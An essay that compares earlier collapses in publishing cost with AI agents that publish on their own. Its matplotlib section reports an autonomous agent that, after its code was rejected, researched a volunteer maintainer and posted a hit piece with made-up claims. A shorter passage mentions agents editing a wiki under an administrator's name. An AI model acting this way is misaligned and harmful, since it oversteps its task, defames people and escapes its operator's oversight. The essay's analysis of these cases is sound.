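# Earlier collapses in publishing cost as a guide to autonomous AI authorship

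## What became cheaper each time, and what followed?

The cost of publishing is what someone has to spend, in money, time or risk, to put a text in front of strangers. It has fallen steeply several times. Johannes Gutenberg's press, in operation in Mainz from around 1450, made copies cheaper. Royal control of the London press broke down in 1641. In the 1830s American newspapers began to sell for one cent, and in the 1990s email and the web let people publish without paper. Each fall brought a surge of new writing, some of it anonymous, seditious or scandalous. Governments, courts and publishers responded with licences, prosecutions, taxes, rules requiring publications to carry names, and new professional habits.

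Costs are now falling again. Language models, AI systems that generate text on request, have made the writing itself cheap, and people increasingly run them as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. A self-publishing agent decides what to write and posts it publicly without a person approving the text. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it running and could stop it.

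### Four costs

The price of a book or newspaper covers four costs that have changed quite separately. Composing is working out what to say and writing it down. Copying turns one text into many. Distributing gets the copies to readers. The fourth, which people tend to forget, is answering for the text. An author or printer may face a fine, prison, a lawsuit or a ruined reputation, and that risk is an expense like ink or paper.

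Most press law affects the cost of answering for a published text. Licensing requires official approval before anyone may print a text. Seditious libel is the crime of publishing words that bring the government or its officers into contempt. Defamation is a false statement that damages a person's reputation, and libel is its written form.

Other rules ensure that someone can be punished. An imprint is the printed statement of who printed or published a text and where. A responsible editor is a named person who is legally answerable for everything in a periodical. Cascade liability passes responsibility from author to editor, publisher, printer and distributor until a court can reach someone. Several of these people are intermediaries, meaning printers, booksellers, hosts or platforms that carry other people's text.

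| | Composing | Copying | Distributing | Answering for the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand press, from about 1450 | No change | Fell sharply | Stayed dear | Light at first, heavier after the Reformation |
| London, 1641 | No change | No change | Little change | Fell suddenly |
| Penny press, 1830s | No change | Fell | Fell, through street sales | Little change |
| Email and web, 1990s | Little change | Fell to almost nothing | Fell to almost nothing | Varied by country |
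| Language models, 2020s | Falling fast | Already almost nothing | Already almost nothing | Unsettled |

### The hand press

*New Media and Market Structure* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2017) gives an example of how the press made copying cheaper. In 1483 the Ripoli press in Italy spent 3 florins on typesetting for every 20 pages of an edition of Plato, and printed almost 1,000 copies. A good scribe charged 1 florin to copy 20 pages once. Spread over the whole run, the typesetting cost per copy was about a 330th of the scribe's fee. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* quotes an estimate that copying labour fell 341-fold, which probably comes from a similar calculation.

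Book prices fell by much less than that, because a printer still had to buy paper and type. A full set of equipment cost four to ten years of a skilled worker's wages in the mid-1500s. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, puts the fall between 1450 and 1500 at two-thirds, relying on work by the economic historians Jan Luiten van Zanden and Gregory Clark. The starting point is shaky because Clark found only 32 English price quotations from before 1450, for manuscripts of very different size and quality. AI Impacts adds that paper had been replacing parchment, which may already have been pulling prices down. A Dutch series shows roughly a five-fold fall between 1460 and 1550, but there is no earlier trend to compare it with. I trust the direction and rough size of the fall, but not the exact fraction.

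Writing for the LSE Business Review, Dittmar and Seabold found that the raw price of books fell 2.4 per cent a year for more than a century after Gutenberg, or 1.7 per cent after they adjusted for content, format, illustrations and coloured inks. At the raw rate, prices would fall about 70 per cent in fifty years, in line with the two-thirds figure, and about 91 per cent in a hundred years.

They also found that when one more printing firm set up in a city, book prices there fell by 25 per cent. Nearly 40 per cent of cities with printing had only one firm, and printers often colluded where there were several, so buyers in many places got only part of the saving from the press. Distance also protected local printers, because it was often easier to reprint a book in the next city than to ship it there. Dittmar reports that in the late 1500s a journey of about 360 km added 20 per cent to the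 price of a book, and that moving 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days.

Qiyi Zhao, an economic historian at Stanford, disputes this picture of sheltered local markets. In the 2025 paper *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450-1550*, Zhao argues that printers mostly avoided competing head-on by selling different books from one another and trading them widely. If Zhao is right, the 25 per cent figure describes a narrower part of the business than it seems to. Zhao also finds, more importantly for what came later, that besides making medieval books cheaper, printing favoured a greater variety of books, and shorter and simpler ones for poorer and less educated readers. This makes commercial sense, since a printer paid for type and paper up front and got the money back only as copies sold, and a short book tied up less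 money.

Output grew along with the market. AI Impacts calculates that the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43, using estimates that multiply the titles in library catalogues by a guessed print run. Religious controversy grew too. Dittmar and Seabold found that Protestant ideas spread most in German cities where several printers were already competing before Luther published his theses in 1517. Rulers had mostly left printing alone until then, but some cities began to restrict it once they saw its effects. Suppression had also become harder. Robertson, in *Censorship and Conflict in Seventeenth-Century England*, quotes an anonymous rhyme in which a printer produces more in a day than one man could once write in a year.

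### London after 1641

The next collapse came from a legal change rather than from printing technology. In 1641 Parliament abolished Star Chamber, a royal court that had tightened the rules on printing as recently as 1637. This removed much of the machinery for punishing printers, so publishing a text became less risky. *De facto freedom, de facto authority* (Mendle, 1995) describes the end of a century-long partnership between the crown and the Stationers' Company, the London guild that ran the book trade.

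The number of surviving titles rose sharply in the early 1640s. Far Outliers (2023), a blog quoting a history of the period, gives just over 600 a year for the 1630s, 848 for 1640 and 2,042 for 1641. Clegg (2009), in *The end of censorship*, cites the historian David Cressy's figures of 2,177 for 1641 and 4,188 for 1642. No year matched the 1642 total again before the eighteenth century.

Some of this surge reflects how the titles were collected. A London bookseller, George Thomason, set out to buy everything that appeared in those years, and his purchases account for 721 of the titles from 1641 and 2,134 of those from 1642. Lahti, Ilomäki and Tolonen (2015), in *A Quantitative Study of History in the English Short-Title Catalogue (ESTC), 1470–1800*, warn that his collection contributes to the peaks in the catalogue. Removing every item he bought overcorrects, since other copies of many of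 them must have survived, but it still leaves about 1,460 titles for 1641 and 2,050 for 1642, far above the level of the 1630s. The surge was therefore real, though perhaps smaller than in the raw count.

Its cause is less certain. Clegg notes that most historians credit the end of censorship, while the bibliographers D. F. McKenzie and Sheila Lambert doubt it. Barnard, in *The Cambridge History of the Book in Britain*, says the earlier controls were inconsistent and usually ineffective, and that tradesmen were already printing anonymously and dividing up the work to avoid detection. There was also suddenly a great deal to write about. Civil war broke out in the first full year without Star Chamber, so the title counts can't separate the two explanations. I suspect both contributed, since either fear among printers or a lack of public interest would have kept the numbers down.

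In *The printing explosion 1640-1660* (reposted 2026), the historian Christopher Hill argues that, for the first time in England, a would-be author needed only a printer who thought the idea would sell. He counts some 20,000 books and pamphlets over the two decades, most of them by people whom academics regarded as illiterate because they had little Latin or Greek. Mendle gives a less flattering account of the new popular journalism, in which the writers were often young and several had dropped out of Cambridge.

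### Newspapers for a cent

The penny press was the mass-market newspapers that sold for one cent in American cities from the 1830s. According to EBSCO's *Birth of the Penny Press*, they replaced six-cent papers. New York had eleven of these dailies, with an average circulation of about 1,700. A subscription cost six to ten dollars a year in advance, more than most skilled workers earned in a week. According to City Journal's *When New York Became the U.S. Media Capital*, the largest paper in the country sold 4,500 copies in 1833.

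On 3 September 1833 a printer named Benjamin Day launched the *New York Sun* at one cent. ArtsJournal's *The Birth Of America’s Penny Press*, quoting the *New York Review of Books*, gives its circulation as 5,000 within four months, 10,000 within a year and 19,000 within two years. By then the *Sun* alone was selling about as many copies as all the six-cent dailies together had sold a few years before (eleven papers at 1,700 copies each, or 18,700).

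The one-cent price came before the steam press, so steam, though often given the credit, doesn't quite explain it. According to Big Think's *The 1835 moon hoax*, Day moved up to a faster two-cylinder press and only later to steam. The price was possible at the start because papers were paid for differently, with readers buying single copies in the street and advertisers paying to reach them. Steam then raised the maximum output to as many as 4,000 newspapers an hour, according to Macmillan's *The Penny Press Era*.

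Most of the imitators failed. The University of Illinois Library reports that New Yorkers founded as many as 35 penny papers in the 1830s, and that only the *Sun* and James Gordon Bennett's *New York Herald* survived the decade. The *Herald* reached 60,000 copies a day by 1860, according to its entry in the Papers of Abraham Lincoln. Police and court reports were a large part of what sold the papers, and the scandals in them made the penny press notorious. Someone had to sit in court and take notes, so the cost of writing a newspaper, if anything, went up.

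### The web, and then the words

Email and the web removed most of the remaining cost of copying and distribution. In the 1990s, anyone with a connection could email ten thousand addresses for about the price of emailing ten, or put up a page for readers in other countries without paying a printer or newsboy. Because the price ended up near zero, a yearly rate of decline doesn't mean much here.

Through all of this, composing a text still went only as fast as a human could write. A press, a steam engine or a mail server could copy a text but not write a new one, so producing many different texts took many writers, as in London in the 1640s. When one person put out a large volume, it was mostly copies of the same text. This limited how many different texts could appear, and it also meant that each text had a human author whom an official could in principle find.

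Language models remove that limit, and their price is falling faster than the price of books ever did. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports research by Epoch AI that tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on an exam of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question; less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents.

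Book prices fell 2.4 per cent a year, so a 13-fold drop took about 105 years. AI prices would take a little over eight months to fall by the same proportion as the cut from six cents to one that launched the *Sun*.

The comparison needs some discounting because none of the five benchmarks tests prose, so they are only a proxy for the cost of composing. The decline also slows as an ability gets older. Roodman and Bye find a 75-fold yearly fall when models first reach a given level, and a 4.7-fold yearly fall two years later. Models have been able to write a passable pamphlet for some time, so I'd guess the lower rate is more accurate for most of what a self-publishing agent might post. Even at that rate, one year's fall equals more than sixty years of falling book prices. An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (2025), estimates a fall of 5 to 10 times a year, which is slower than Epoch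 AI's figure but hardly changes the conclusion.

Readers of Roodman and Bye's post raised two further objections. One was that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in cost may be a subsidy that could end. The other was that finished work also needs checking, often by a person, and the cost of checking falls much more slowly. I find the second more interesting because publishers can skip the check. A newspaper that cares about accuracy will keep paying for it, but the operator of a self-publishing agent has by definition decided to do without a person's approval, so the savings are largest for those who care least whether the text is true.

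### Four tests

The countermeasures to these floods can be judged by the same four questions, whatever the century.

1. Did the harm fall? The answer depends on what counts as harm. Charles I's ministers would have put criticism of bishops high on the list, and few people would now. The fairer measure is harm that a court today would still recognise, such as damaging lies, fraud or incitement to violence. A drop in the number of titles isn't evidence of it.
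2. Was the rule easily evaded? Printers left their names off, or moved the work abroad. Barnard notes that Bibles printed in Holland undercut English ones, in a trade that nobody could police effectively.
3. How much lawful writing did it suppress? This is the hardest to measure, because a book that nobody dared to write leaves no trace. Sometimes the end of a rule gives a glimpse. Hill lists works by Francis Bacon, Richard Hooker and the jurist Edward Coke that reached print only after censorship collapsed, although Barnard thinks that expression had been relatively free all along.
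4. Did it last? Some rules fail because the body that enforces them disappears, as Star Chamber did, and others because a new way of publishing gets around them.

The questions are related. A rule that is easy to evade can still suppress a good deal of lawful writing, because the people who obey it are mostly those who weren't causing the trouble. And a rule may have lasted a century only because officials stopped enforcing it.

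## What are AI agents publishing on their own?

Those four tests can only be applied to actual publishing, and outsiders have been able to check very little of what AI agents publish. People post a great deal of AI-written text, but agents that publish on their own are rarer, or at least harder to prove. The best-documented case is from February 2026, when an agent attacked a volunteer programmer by name after he turned down its code.

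### The matplotlib case

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. Volunteers maintain it, and people download it about 130 million times a month. One of those volunteers, Scott Shambaugh, wrote the fullest account of the affair, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026). He explains that coding agents had brought the project a surge of poor contributions, so its maintainers required a human in the loop for any new code, someone who could show that they understood the change.

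Shambaugh had spotted a small way to make the library faster. He says he spent longer describing the problem and solution and running the timings than changing the code would have taken. He did this to leave an easy first task for a newcomer.

On 10 February 2026 an agent with the account name crabby-rathbun did the task instead and opened a pull request, which is how contributors on the code-hosting site GitHub ask a project to accept their changes. The agent had replaced one function with a faster equivalent in three files and measured a 36 per cent drop in running time, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. It blogged as "MJ Rathbun" and ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer that was then only weeks old.

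Shambaugh closed the request, noting that the task was meant for human contributors. The agent described its next steps in a log on its own blog, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026). It searched GitHub for Shambaugh's past work on matplotlib and found at least seven accepted speed improvements, one of them a gain of 25 per cent. It then accused him of hypocrisy, because that change had been accepted while its own 36 per cent improvement had not. It wrote a post of about 1,100 words, published it on a website hosted by GitHub, and linked to it in a comment under the closed request. The link was wrong, so it deleted the comment and posted a corrected one. The log ends with plans to watch for Shambaugh's reply and to document future incidents in support of rights for AI contributors.

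The log is a model's account of itself, but other people saw the results. Software developer Simon Willison quoted the comment on his blog that week (Willison, 2026).

According to the attack post, Shambaugh felt threatened by a machine that could do his job, lashed out, and was protecting his "little fiefdom". The agent had no evidence about his state of mind. Shambaugh says it also presented made-up details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet. The grievance was weaker than it looked, because the maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and varied too much between machines to merge from anyone.

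The post still persuaded people. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog rather than to his own account or the GitHub thread. He didn't count them, and he has a stake in the dispute. News coverage added more errors, and the news site Ars Technica withdrew an article that contained AI-invented quotations from Shambaugh.

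The agent then apologized in a post quoted by the blogger DeepakNess and promised to read projects' policies before contributing. The attack stayed online, and the agent kept sending code to other projects and blogging about it.

Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now lists agents opening requests or posting comments among the unacceptable uses of AI, and the project asks contributors to disclose any AI help in its request form. The *AI Policy* of NumPy, another widely used Python library, also bars agents from submitting code on their own. Such rules cover only a project's own pages, and neither project controls the agent's blog, where the attack on Shambaugh appeared.

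### What rests on the operator's word

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. In a statement Shambaugh published, the operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched it between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything it did. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports that the operator apologized "if" the experiment had harmed Shambaugh.

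The agent had standing instructions to find and fix bugs in scientific projects and to set its own reminders for nearly everything. It was also told to keep a blog so that the operator could read about its work instead of receiving messages. When it reported a comment, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it, and says they responded to the backlash only by telling the agent to act more professionally.

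Much depends on a few unsigned sentences in the statement, and one of them reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". It sits between two denials, so the operator almost certainly left out a "not".

| Operator's claim | Support from elsewhere |
|---|---|
| The agent worked for days with little supervision | It was active on GitHub at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack 8 hours in |
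| Nobody ordered the attack | None |
| Nobody read the post before it went up | None |
| The published personality file is the one the agent used | The agent's blog carried a matching copy without the last few lines, but the operator could post there too |
| The only guidance about its conduct came after the attack | A comment from the agent, which also claimed to have deployed itself |

The activity data come from Shambaugh, who built on a method that a reader sent him. They can't settle whether the agent acted on its own, because a message from its operator would leave no trace on GitHub.

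Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent acted without instruction or approval, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5 per cent that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. He points to the speed of the research and writing, and to a style unlike the operator's, which has spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. He also argues that a troll would hardly have apologised and then stopped at one attack. As evidence against autonomy, he lists the operator's anonymity, the six days of silence, and the fact that the operator could have messaged the agent at any moment. A reader who commented on his post thought a person was probably role-playing through the agent, because the attack broke so sharply with the tone of the rest of the blog.

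Most of this evidence counts against a person having typed the post, so the low odds on a human impostor look sound. It is weak evidence about whether a person asked for the post, because a ten-word instruction would have produced the same text in the same style at the same speed. The split between 75 and 20 therefore depends mostly on the operator's account and on guesses about motive.

The personality file makes it harder to tell who decided. OpenClaw agents load a plain-English file called SOUL.md at the start of each session. In this agent's file, it was "a scientific programming God" that should hold strong opinions, refuse to let humans or AI intimidate it, and champion free speech. Its "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private material. The file contained none of the elaborate prompts people use to get around a model's safety training. The agent was also invited to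 edit the file, and the operator claims not to know when the line "Don't stand down" was added. So either a person or the agent may have written the combative parts.

Shambaugh thinks the degree of autonomy hardly matters to victims, since personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. He is right about victims, but autonomy matters more to anyone writing rules, because a ban on ordering such attacks would not cover an operator who ordered none and wasn't monitoring the agent. Even by the operator's own account, a person decided there would be a blog, and the agent chose whom to attack and when.

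Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026) reports that the operator has since deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. Nobody has publicly named the operator, so Shambaugh has no one to sue, even if the law would hold the operator liable. He has called for rules that would make agents traceable to their owners.

### Three grades of autonomy

Two decisions separate the known cases: who settles what the text will be, and whether anyone approves it before it goes out.

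When a person posts AI text, that person makes both decisions. Several novels are examples, including *Shy Girl*, a horror story that the publisher Hachette cancelled in 2026 after an outside analysis found it to be largely AI-generated. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions the case. A smaller example is a comment under one of Shambaugh's posts, signed by "Ember", an OpenClaw agent, with a note that its human had posted it. According to the comment, Ember's SOUL.md required it to ask before acting externally. Ember ran on the same software as MJ Rathbun, but its owner had kept the approval step.

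A person running a text-producing pipeline decides what kind of text to produce and how much, then leaves the rest to software. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a romance author, identified as "Coral Hart", who reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold roughly 50,000 copies. That is a novel at least every other day, which leaves little time for revision. Hart may well have read every page, but this is still a pipeline because the output no longer depends on how fast the author can write. A seller who skipped the reading could publish even faster.

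Self-publishing agents are the most autonomous grade, and MJ Rathbun was one if its operator told the truth. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes agents that took over an old German-language wiki and made some of their edits under an administrator's name. Willison recalls that in December 2025 agents from the AI Village project sent prominent open-source programmers unsolicited "acts of kindness", though these were messages to individuals, not publications.

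Well-documented cases of AI agents attacking people are still scarce. In mid-November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) publicly asked whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment, and the example he linked to was Shambaugh's. His post suggests that there was still no obvious list nine months after Shambaugh's case, though it can't show that there were no other cases.

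In practice, the grades of autonomy overlap. When someone approves 500 posts a day without reading them, human review is only nominal.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, shows how hard it is to tell agents' posts from people's. It opened on 28 January 2026 for AI agents only. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, check the site and post, comment or do nothing. Within days they appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and drafting manifestos against humanity, and screenshots spread worldwide.

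People were involved in much of this activity. The security company Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone, and its report *Hacking Moltbook* says that the site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Anyone could post as an agent with a simple web request, and the site had no way to check whether an agent was an AI. Fortune (2026) quoted Wiz's head of threat exposure calling the site largely "humans operating fleets of bots". The security flaws show that people could post as agents, but not how often they did.

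Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to distinguish autonomous agents from human-prompted ones by when they posted. An agent left on its schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while one prompted by a person should post at irregular ones. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours, give or take an hour, scores about 0.25. Li classified accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

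Li classified 15.3 per cent of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li traced six viral themes back to their first appearance, and none began with a clearly autonomous account. One theme, agents writing about "my human", came from the platform's suggestions for what to post.

These are shares of accounts, not posts. The autonomous accounts posted about twice as often as the human-influenced ones (a median of 11.3 posts a day against 5.0), so their share of posts was probably higher. Shambaugh cites the study as showing that about 54 per cent of Moltbook activity came from humans masquerading as bots. That goes further than Li's figures support, because a person who tells an agent to post immediately has influenced it without impersonating it.

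The timing test can misclassify accounts in both directions. A spam script that runs every four hours would pass as autonomous, and an unsupervised agent on a laptop that someone keeps switching off would look human. Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Accounts with irregular timing came back first and made up 87.7 per cent of those posting in the first six hours, against 36.9 per cent overall. But Li also attributes a surge of regular posting over the following days to scheduled agents not needing to be reconnected. The two claims can't both be right, so the percentages are best treated as rough.

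Li's data also include a clear case of scripted commenting. Four accounts produced about a third of all comments, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that a script was working through the posts one by one, although the comments varied more than ordinary ones did.

Some observers deny that Moltbook had any autonomous agents. Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes *MIT Technology Review*'s verdict that even the bot-written posts were "more puppetry than autonomy", because people set up the accounts and wrote the prompts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) similarly argues that an agent behaves more like a programmable persona than an independent actor, because files like SOUL.md fix its beliefs, manner and topics.

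That is a fair description of where the opinions came from, but it doesn't show that anyone approved the posts. A newspaper owner who hires a columnist with known views shapes every column without reading any in advance, and an operator who writes a personality file and then leaves the agent to run is in much the same position. Probably nobody approved what the accounts running on a schedule posted, so they still count as self-publishing agents.

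Such agents may not keep publishing for long. Of the 629 accounts that Li first classed as autonomous, 474 did not post in the later part of the study. The site kept growing for a time. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), Garcia, Giordano De Marzo and Andres Marin analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. They found that activity and popularity followed much the same statistical patterns as in human online communities, with a few accounts and posts getting most of the attention.

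### Novels on Amazon

The best measurement of how much AI text people are selling comes from self-published fiction. In July 2026 Chakrabarty and colleagues reported on 14,419 genre novels, mostly romance, fantasy and thrillers, published as e-books on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They dropped books that had hardly ever sold, drew titles at random within each genre, and matched them to daily sales records from one of the five big publishers. None of the books came with a statement about whether AI had written any of the text.

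They ran the full text of every book, chapter by chapter, through Pangram, a commercial AI detector that divides a text into short passages and labels each one. A book's score is the percentage of its passages that don't get the label "Human Written", and they classed books scoring above 25 per cent as having substantial AI text.

These books made up 20 per cent of titles but only 12.1 per cent of sales and 11.3 per cent of revenue in the first 90 days after release, counting pre-orders. Books with no detected AI text made up 62.9 per cent of titles and 71.7 per cent of sales. The pattern holds at other cutoffs, and sales per book were lower where AI use was heavier. With a 10 per cent cutoff, the AI group has 24.9 per cent of titles and 16.1 per cent of sales, and with a 50 per cent cutoff it has 15.0 per cent of titles and 7.9 per cent of sales.

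The averages don't show how steeply the AI group's share of sales rose, from almost nothing in early 2023 to roughly 20 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. A few of its books did very well, and the top earner made $643,000 from 80,431 copies in its first year.

The number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold over three years while revenue grew 8.9-fold, so the average selling title earned less than half as much. But the sample contains only books released from January 2023 onwards, so the first quarter had few titles and the number would have grown even if nobody had used AI. Older books in the sample that still sell a copy now and then also lower the average. A better measure of the growth in publishing is an estimate by the economists Reimers and Waldfogel, cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues, that new book releases have almost tripled since 2022. The number of surviving London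 titles rose by about the same factor in 1641.

Chakrabarty and colleagues compare each year's new releases over the same launch period, so that differences in the books' ages don't distort the results. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres. Among books with no detected AI text it fell in seven of eight, so weak AI titles pulling down the average don't fully explain the decline. The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where AI text appeared latest and is least common. Revenue per selling book there rose 35 per cent among books with no detected AI text.

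That fits the idea that a flood of AI books takes money from human authors, but it doesn't prove it. The data are observational, and genres differ in many other ways. Readers' tastes may have shifted, or romance may have been about to decline anyway.

The detector is the other weak point. Pangram's published error rates are very low, with 0.04 per cent of human texts wrongly flagged. One wrongly flagged passage would move a human-written novel out of the "no AI text" group, but it would take a great many to put the novel above 25 per cent AI text. AI text that the detector misses counts as human, so the true share of AI-heavy books may be above 20 per cent.

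The study measures volume, not autonomy. Pangram scores only the text, so a novel that someone spent six months writing with a model can get the same score as one that a script produced overnight. Author names don't help much either, because one writer may use several pen names and several people may share one. Among the 385 names that released further AI-heavy books after their first, 287 increased their output, and the most productive quarter accounted for 60.5 per cent of those later books. That looks like people running pipelines, picking the genre and collecting the money, but an agent that wrote and listed novels without its owner's approval would look the same in the sales data.

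## Did approving texts before publication work?

If MJ Rathbun's operator told the truth, nobody read its attack on Shambaugh before it was published. For more than 150 years, English governments tried to stop books from being printed without official approval. According to Goff's *Early English Newspapers and the Law*, in 1538 Henry VIII forbade anyone to print a book until the Privy Council or its deputies had examined and licensed it. Later governments rewrote the rule, let it lapse and revived it before it ended for good in 1695.

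### Who read the books, and who searched the printing houses

The Crown left much of the policing to the book trade. *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557* (Deazley, 2008) explains that the charter gave the Stationers' Company exclusive control over printing in England, and that its members secured the right to publish a work through the Company's own procedures. The Company therefore had its own reasons to hunt for illegal presses, since a press that printed seditious pamphlets could also print cheap copies of a member's best seller.

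| | Star Chamber decree, 1637 | Parliament's order, 1643 | Licensing Act, 1662 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who read the texts | Judges, secretaries of state, the Earl Marshal, bishops and universities, divided by subject | About 30 licensers, twelve of them for theology | Much the same division as in 1637, with a Surveyor of the Press |
| Who searched | The Stationers and licensed printers | The Stationers and officers of both Houses | The Stationers and the king's messengers |
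| In force | 1637 to 1641 | From 1643, with further measures in 1647 and 1649 | 1662 to 1679, and 1685 to 1695 |

The seventeenth-century historian John Rushworth preserved the 33 articles of the 1637 Star Chamber decree in *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*. Under the decree, the applicant gave the licenser two handwritten copies of a book. The licenser signed one and kept the other so that he could check later whether anyone had altered the text. The printer then had to print the licence at the front of the book. Even reprints needed a new licence. According to Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637* (2008), publishers had been adding objectionable passages to new editions of books that a licenser had already approved.

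Most of the other articles dealt with the means of printing. Twenty named master printers could run presses, usually no more than two each, and every one had to put up a £300 bond against printing unlicensed work. Four founders could cast type. A carpenter who built a press, or a smith who forged ironwork for one, had to tell the Company first. Anyone else who set up a press faced the pillory and a whipping through the City of London. The judges blamed much of the illegal printing on journeymen who couldn't find work, and they obliged master printers to employ them.

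Deazley quotes the literary historian Joseph Loewenstein, who judged that everything new in the decree, with two exceptions, served the London Stationers' monopolies. The decree lapsed four years later, when Star Chamber was abolished.

Parliament restored licensing in June 1643 under its own control. In the preamble (*An Ordinance for the Regulating of Printing*, 1911, British History Online), members admitted that their earlier orders had had "little or no effect". There were too many secret presses to find them all. Some of the offenders were Stationers, and a few had taken revenge on the Company's informers by pirating their most profitable titles. The new searchers could break down doors, seize presses and arrest everyone involved, from the author to the person who stitched the pages.

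British History Online's *A Particular of the Names of the Licensers* (1911) lists the people who were supposed to read texts before publication. They included the president of the physicians' college, the schoolmaster of St Paul's for poetry and history, and an astrologer, John Booker, for almanacs. Small pamphlets, the kind of text that worried Parliament most, went to the clerk of the Stationers' Company. More than 4,000 titles survive from 1642. If half were small pamphlets and their printers had submitted them all, the clerk would have had about seven to read every working day. Many printers clearly published their pamphlets without submitting them.

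Writers and printers had several ways round the rules. Radicals such as the pamphleteer Richard Overton ran secret presses, and others had their work printed abroad. Deazley gives Clegg's estimate that continental imprints averaged 31 a year before 1621, rose to 59 that year as English demand grew for news of the war in Europe, and then averaged 46 for three years. A licence could also be little more than a formality. Liberty Fund's *Milton and Freedom of Speech* reproduces one that a bishop's chaplain signed on the last day of 1632, when 227 pages of the book it covered were already in print and only about 17 remained in manuscript. An editor insists in a note that there must have been an earlier licence, but the printer may simply have started without one.

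The *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* returned to the division of subjects that Star Chamber had used. The main change was in enforcement, and *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley, 2008) describes how responsibility for it moved from the Stationers towards the king's messengers and the Surveyor of the Press. From 1663 the Surveyor was Roger L'Estrange, who distrusted the Stationers and thought the printers and booksellers who were supposed to enforce the rules were undermining them. His suspicion was reasonable, since a bookseller who searched a rival's shop for seditious books might also be selling them.

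Under L'Estrange, this version of pre-publication approval shrank the newspaper press to little more than the official *London Gazette*. It succeeded only by the government's standard, because most of what disappeared was news that courts today would protect.

### Milton's case against licensing

In November 1644, the poet John Milton attacked the previous year's licensing order in *Areopagitica*, a pamphlet addressed to Parliament. He first argued that Athens and Rome had punished blasphemy and libel but never made authors ask permission to publish, and that licensing came from the popes and the Inquisition. He admitted that bad people can invent a good thing, so he asked readers only to treat licensing with suspicion.

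Milton also compared books to food and argued that a sensible reader can use even a bad one to recognise and refute error. He thought that virtue that has never met temptation is worth little. He added that anyone who believes books corrupt must explain why they won't corrupt the licensers, who have to read all of them.

Milton then argued that the order couldn't work. A royalist libel against Parliament was coming out every week despite it. To enforce it thoroughly, officials would have to list every objectionable book already in circulation and inspect all foreign ones, and they would end up copying the Inquisition. The learned people suited to the work would find it unbearable to read huge, badly handwritten manuscripts all day, so it would fall to people who were ignorant, careless or after money. Milton claimed that the current licensers were already tired of the job.

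Finally, Milton argued that licensing would harm learning. An author who wanted to add a new idea while the book was being printed would have to go back to the licenser, perhaps a dozen times, while the press stood idle. Licensers would pass only what people already believed. He thought truth did not need licensing, because it would win "in a free and open encounter".

Milton opposed approval before publication but accepted punishment afterwards. He would not tolerate Catholicism or anything absolutely impious or evil. He approved of Parliament's earlier order that every book have at least its printer's name registered, and for unregistered books that proved harmful or libellous he recommended "the fire and the executioner". The First Amendment Encyclopedia notes that in the 1650s he served as censor of the main newspaper, *Mercurius Politicus*. In 1660 the restored king, Charles II, ordered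 the suppression of two of Milton's own books, a kind of control that *Areopagitica* had not opposed.

Milton was right that licensing was failing in the 1640s, when the men who ran the system admitted that they couldn't find the presses. But he was generalising from a country at war. Under L'Estrange, a settled government made licensing work against at least one kind of publication, and independent newspapers nearly disappeared. A newspaper has to come out regularly and reach its readers openly, so its printer is much easier to catch than someone who prints a single pamphlet and moves on. L'Estrange doesn't fit Milton's portrait of the weary licenser either, since he kept the post until 1688 with apparent enthusiasm.

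The claim that truth wins is harder to test. Milton assumed that someone would answer a false book, and he pointed to the many people whose profession was to defend the truth. He also assumed that readers would see the reply. In the matplotlib case, Shambaugh answered, but the agent still persuaded many of the readers who went straight to its blog.

Milton's complaint that licensing insults authors is much weaker when an AI agent publishes its own work. He was defending a writer who had researched, reflected and consulted friends, and then had to submit to a hurried official who might know less. An operator who hasn't read the text can hardly claim the same insult. The argument about readers still applies, because people can learn from a text or spot its faults whoever wrote it.

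### Why the Commons let the Act lapse

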